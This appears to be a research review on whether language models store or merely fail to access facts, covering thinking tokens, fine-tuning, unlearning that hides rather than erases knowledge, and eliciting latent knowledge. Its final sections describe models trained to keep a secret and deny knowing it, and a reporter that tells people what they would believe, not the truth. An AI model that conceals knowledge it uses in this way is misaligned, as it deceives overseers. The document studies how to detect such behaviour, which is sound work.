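Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking lets the models reach answers they could hardly reach otherwise. But at high k, pass@k also rises when a model makes a wider range of guesses, and they found that the models often list candidate answers while thinking. This objection applies less to the improvement in pass@1.

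Thinking did not help mainly by breaking questions into steps, either. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step. Thinking did not help more on questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning than on the rest, though there were too few of them to rule out a moderate difference.

In the first of their main experiments, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. These are the shares of single answers that were right:

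| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out a few questions, 25 from one set and 39 from the other, so the comparison is approximate, but meaningless filler seems to have produced most of the improvement in single answers. Part of this might come from the model working better in its thinking mode, which its training may have favoured. To check, Gekhman and colleagues wrote the phrase only once, and the model did worse than when it was repeated, so the length of the filler also matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, longer filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which performance declined.

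A model can use filler tokens because each one adds hidden states that later positions can read through attention. But fixed filler only adds parallel computation. When a model writes out its reasoning, it feeds intermediate results back in at the first layer. Fixed filler doesn't do this, so it should not fix a two-step question where the model finds the intermediate answer in too late a layer to use it for the second step.

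Filler never matched normal thinking across the full range of k, so the researchers also tested the content of the thinking. They had another model extract the facts Gemini had written while thinking, removing any that repeated the question or stated its answer. They then gave Gemini the remaining facts and asked the question again. The facts helped considerably more than filler of the same length, even with thinking switched off. When the list of facts replaced the thinking text, Gemini did as well on EntityQuestions as with its full thinking.

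Gemini named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings that it had generated itself, but named the seventh king when given filler text instead. The list may have helped by ruling out nine wrong names or by giving the model a sequence to continue. Gekhman and colleagues use the term "factual priming" for the general effect, in which related facts help a model recall an answer.

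The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. Removing every fact that mentioned the answer reduced the benefit, but it remained well above that of filler. Gemini produced all these facts itself, so the experiment avoids one problem with the Wikipedia passages, which give the model outside information.

A model can also recall false facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking text was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the facts and the answers, so the researchers also compared samples within each question. They fitted a line predicting the accuracy of samples with false facts from the accuracy of samples without them. The slope was about 0.85,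 which they took as evidence that false facts make answers less accurate.

That is weak evidence, because random error in the predictor also pulls a slope below 1, and some of these accuracies came from as few as ten samples. In a simulation, keeping only the samples whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The selection relied on a model that checked each fact with a web search, so a model answering from memory couldn't make it alone.

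### Fine-tuning on other facts

Researchers can also test access by fine-tuning a model to answer questions about some facts and then asking it about others. Suppose a model can't answer the Boardwalk question until it is fine-tuned on questions about rivers and chess players. The fine-tuning included nothing about bands, so unless the model guessed, it must have learned the name in its earlier training. Allen-Zhu and Li used this design, fine-tuning their networks on half of the invented people and testing them on the other half.

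*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) finds that reasoning models do not think in the way that best helps them recall facts unless the prompt tells them to think step by step. It also reports that rewarding models for right answers through reinforcement learning can teach them to retrieve stored facts better.

Zhong and colleagues found that prompts can improve guessing even when the training and test facts are kept separate. When they fine-tuned a BERT with random weights on their training facts, it got more test facts right than random networks did with the best prompts. Fine-tuning therefore needs at least as strict a control for guessing as prompting does.

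Invented facts can help separate better access to stored knowledge from better guessing. A researcher could include some of them in a model's original training, keep others out, and then fine-tune the model on questions about neither group. Suppose accuracy then rises from 20% to 60% on the facts the model saw and from 2% to 7% on those it didn't. The 5-point rise on unseen facts can only come from better guessing, which leaves about 35 points of the rise on seen facts as evidence of better access.

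A model may have stored facts even if fine-tuning doesn't improve its accuracy on them, as was true of Allen-Zhu and Li's network trained with one biography per person. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, an improvement doesn't show that any prompt would have made the original model produce the facts.

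## Why the distinction matters for evaluation, deletion and honesty

When a model names the wrong band for the Boardwalk question, the way to fix it depends on whether the model ever learned the answer. If it did, a better prompt may be enough. Otherwise, the developer has to give it an outside source or train it to answer "I don't know".

### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sorted the errors of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected six answers to each question, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. They counted the model as knowing the fact if all six answers were right and as ignorant of it if all six were wrong, and they excluded questions with mixed answers.

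They then asked about the known facts again, with different text before the question. A wrong answer this time counted as an error despite knowledge. They also tested a fix, which was to add an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any issues in the text. The ranges cover three models and two sets of trivia questions:

| Text before the question | Known facts the model now got wrong | Those errors corrected by the instruction | Errors from ignorance corrected by the instruction |
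|---|---|---|---|
| A request to be factual | 4–12% | 17–34% | 2% |
| A request in the voice of an invented person | 4–13% | 21–35% | 2–3% |
| A story about Bob, a weak student who needs only half marks | 4–14% | 17–28% | 1–2% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1–3% |

The design guarantees part of the contrast between the last two columns, because the model had already answered the known facts correctly under another prompt. The instruction added in the first row gave the model almost no new information, yet it corrected many errors, and other wordings worked just as well. Many of these errors therefore seem unstable, and almost any change to the prompt might correct some of them.

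Some of these wrong answers may be ordinary variation. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it will get six out of six right 53% of the time and still be wrong, on average, on one in ten later attempts. Other wrong answers may not be retrieval failures. A model that answers wrongly as Bob may be imitating the character, and one that has just read three wrong answers may be continuing the pattern, like the models Halawi and colleagues tested.

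The "ignorance" label is also uncertain, because six wrong answers to one style of prompt are weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. In *Inside-Out*, probes sometimes ranked the correct answer first even though it never appeared in 1,000 samples.

Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hidden states to distinguish right answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. There were equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The classifier was right 60% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained wrong answers and about 50% of the time in the other settings.

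That is too inaccurate to choose a fix automatically, especially when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 5% of its known facts wrong, and a detector catches 70% of these errors but also flags 30% of the right answers. Only about one in nine flagged answers would be wrong.

A detector also has to suit the particular model. On facts that two models had both encoded, their errors overlapped little (0.1 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1). Classifiers trained on a model's own errors did better than ones trained on a generic list of right and wrong answers.

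### Fine-tuning on new facts

Teaching a model new facts can make it worse at answering questions about old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this in one of Google's PaLM 2 models. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sorted the facts into four groups:

- Highly known, where greedy decoding is always right.
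- Maybe known, where greedy decoding is sometimes right.
- Weakly known, where greedy decoding is never right but sampling sometimes is.
- Unknown, where no answer is right.

During fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on test questions about other facts peaked early, before it had learned many of the unknown facts, and then fell. With a training set that was half unknown, accuracy was 43.0% at the early stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. A linear formula fitted the results well:

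test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

Learning a set of unknown facts that makes up half of the training data therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy even on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

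Stopping early or leaving out the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions, and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers therefore fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. The model had probably learned to decline some questions it could have answered.

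Accuracy on facts that the model recalls unreliably ("maybe-known" facts) was highest after fine-tuning on other maybe-known facts. It reached 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after fine-tuning on highly known facts. All these results come from a single model.

### Whether the old facts are lost

A drop in accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the old facts were erased or became harder to retrieve. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using biographies of invented people. Their model could answer nearly every question about 100,000 people. When they fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original 100,000 fell to about 10% within 150 steps.

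They then briefly retrained copies of the network on half of the old people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for copies taken in the first 150 steps of fine-tuning and 96% for a copy taken at the end. The two halves had no facts in common, so the network must still have stored almost all the facts it had stopped producing.

Old facts can even come back without retraining on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on facts about two groups of people, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list, such as two lists of cities. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the network learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

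To explain this, they split the change in each old fact's logits into two parts:

logits now − logits before fine-tuning = shared change + change specific to this fact

The shared change is the average change across old facts of the same type. Suppose the right hometown has a logit of 10 and a city from the second list has a logit of 7. If fine-tuning adds 5 to the second city's logit for every hometown question, the network will choose that city because its logit is now 12. Subtracting 5 restores the right answer.

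When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The collapse was therefore a temporary loss of access, while the slow decline came from changes to individual facts.

They attribute the recovery to the rescaling step that gives every hidden state the same length. As the shared shift grows, it takes up more of that length and leaves less for the information that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, it needs that information to answer correctly, so further training reverses the shift.

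They found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The old facts partly recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift may have stayed useful for the new facts.

Removing the largest component of the change to each table of weights brought back most of the old facts in both cases, but made recall of the new ones somewhat worse. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) described a similar early collapse as erasure, but that description now looks doubtful.

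Other damage is more selective. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model which countries some invented places were in. Accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by 39 points when it was taught a million places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", but by no more than 4 points when the names were random codes. A shortage of storage space would have done similar harm in both cases, so the main cause was probably interference between similar names.

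In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on real facts, penalising changes to the model's output probabilities during fine-tuning cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. They say that some of the errors may reflect weaker recall rather than lost knowledge. Some loss may still be unavoidable, because *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's limited capacity sets a lower bound on how much it forgets.

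### Silence after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove a fact from a model, for example because the fact is private or dangerous. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, says a model has truly forgotten data only if it behaves like a model trained from scratch without that data. The survey uses the term "behavioural suppression" for cases where the model has only stopped giving the fact in response to ordinary prompts.

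In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) edited the weights of GPT-J and other models to delete single facts, then checked whether the deleted answer was among 20 candidates. It was there 38% of the time when the candidates came from the middle layers' hidden states, and 29% of the time when they came from answers to reworded questions. A defence that also removed the answer from the middle layers cut the 38% to 2.4%, but this type of defence worked less well against methods it was not designed for.

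Allowing 20 candidates makes sense for privacy, because a home address on a list of 20 is hardly private. But finding the answer among 20 candidates is weaker evidence that the model still encodes the fact. If the answer is a country, 20 countries picked at random from about 200 would include it 10% of the time, and 20 plausible ones would include it more often.

The opposite error is also possible, because a fact can be missing from the hidden states but still present in the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's hidden states on chosen subjects. Probes do poorly on the resulting models, but some prompts can still bring out the information.

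Deeb and Roger define a fact as removed if the weights would be the same had the fact been different. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, a model from a world where it was founded in 1949 should have the same weights after unlearning, apart from random variation in training. Formally, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning and the answer is zero.

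Nobody can measure this directly, so they use a test much like that of Zheng and colleagues. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of 20th-century events, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. They then calculate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

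For facts from the models' original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, at settings that did little harm to other knowledge. Guessing inflates this figure because the questions have four options. A model that has lost all of these facts would still score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42% if the original model scored 60%. With the same original score, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score. Even after this correction, the results show that unlearning hid most of the information without removing it.

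But for invented people's birth years, which the models had learned in fine-tuning, two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all of the years. Unlearning tests that rely on invented facts may therefore make the methods look better than they are.

To check the test, Deeb and Roger hid some birth years in a model. They taught it the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts, but a low recovery rate would not prove that the facts were gone. If each fact were hidden in a different way, retraining on some might not reveal the others.

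Later studies mostly agree that current unlearning methods hide knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) finds that widely used methods create neurons that suppress it, and that further training, even on harmless instructions, can bring it back. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising relevant keywords in the prompt recovers much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge, while methods that prevent this tend to damage the model more widely.

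Some newer methods make facts harder to recover. This is the best evidence on the other side, but neither of the following results shows that the information is gone. *Erase or Hide?* proposes a method that beat strong alternatives in two retraining tests. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model can often infer a deleted fact from related ones, and achieves deeper forgetting by also unlearning the facts that support it.

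A model may infer a deleted fact from other facts even if it no longer stores the fact itself. This makes little difference for privacy, since the user gets the answer either way, but it means that a correct answer doesn't prove the model still stores the fact. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using facts that nobody could infer from one another.

Suppressing a fact without erasing it may be enough for some purposes. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning research, describes suppression as the more practical goal because complete erasure is hard to guarantee. Suppression offers less protection when a model's weights are public, since anyone can then try to recover the fact by retraining the model.

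### Eliciting latent knowledge

In the cases so far, a model fails to give the right answer because retrieval fails or because it went through training meant to make it forget. A model might also be able to give the right answer but give a different one because its training rewards that.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a model that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks normal, even though the model may have worked out that the diamond is gone.

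One could train a "reporter" to answer questions using the model's internal state. People can only grade its answers in cases they understand, and two different reporters would answer correctly in all of those cases. One reports what the model has inferred, and the other reports what a person would believe from the evidence available to them. They disagree only where people can't tell which is right. The problem is to find a training method that reliably produces the first. A probe trained on human labels has the same problem.

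Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. They write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and train a probe on the hidden states to give each version a probability of being true. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be low. The training minimises

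penalty = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a penalty of 0.01. The second term rules out the trivial solution of giving both versions 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.25.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers, which suggests that it found something other than what the models were about to say.

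*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) develops the main objection, which is that other properties besides truth also pass this test. If a prompt mentions Alice's opinion, "Alice would agree" is also true of one version and false of the other, and a probe for it could have an equally low penalty. The same applies to "a person watching the video would believe this", so the method doesn't solve the problem of the two reporters.

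The penalty also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false, giving 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, so other information is needed to determine which is which. A 4% improvement over direct questions is small enough that better prompts might match it.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers rarely know whether an ordinary model has any hidden knowledge to find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by training models to keep a known secret. The models learn to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, but deny knowing it when asked. Another language model, the auditor, uses various techniques to guess the secret, and the researchers can score its guess because they chose the secret.

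This makes it possible to compare detection methods fairly, but a high score wouldn't show that a method works on secrets nobody planted. The auditor knows there is a secret to find, so it should also examine models without one to measure how often it wrongly reports a secret. The secrets also come from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results on birth years suggest that facts learned this way can behave differently from facts learned in a model's original training.

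Other experiments tell a model to answer incorrectly. Burns and colleagues found that the truth can remain easy to decode under such instructions, and Tiwari and colleagues found the same in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers know these wrong answers are deliberate because they asked for them, not because of anything the probe detected.

### Why a gap is not evidence of deception

When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, the gap can have many causes other than lying. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every question because of a badly placed threshold, and Palit and colleagues' network stopped giving old answers because new training had shifted all its logits. The gap may also come from the probe, which can learn the task from its labels.

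A gap between what a probe finds and what a model says is evidence of deception only if it is more likely when the model is deceiving than when it isn't. Suppose a probe finds the right answer in 80% of cases where a model withholds it and in 80% of cases where the model fails to retrieve it. Finding the answer then doesn't change the odds of withholding relative to retrieval failure.

A researcher could learn more by asking the same question with and without a sentence that gives the model something to gain from a false answer. This test needs a control because Simhi and colleagues found that even a request in an invented person's voice made models get 4% to 13% of known facts wrong. To show that the incentive matters, the added sentence would have to cause more errors than irrelevant sentences of similar length.

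If a model uses a fact while denying it, that is stronger evidence of withholding, but still not proof. The experiment on line lengths showed that a model can use information without holding it in a verbalizable form. If the model can't put the information into words even when asked, its denial is an error rather than a lie.
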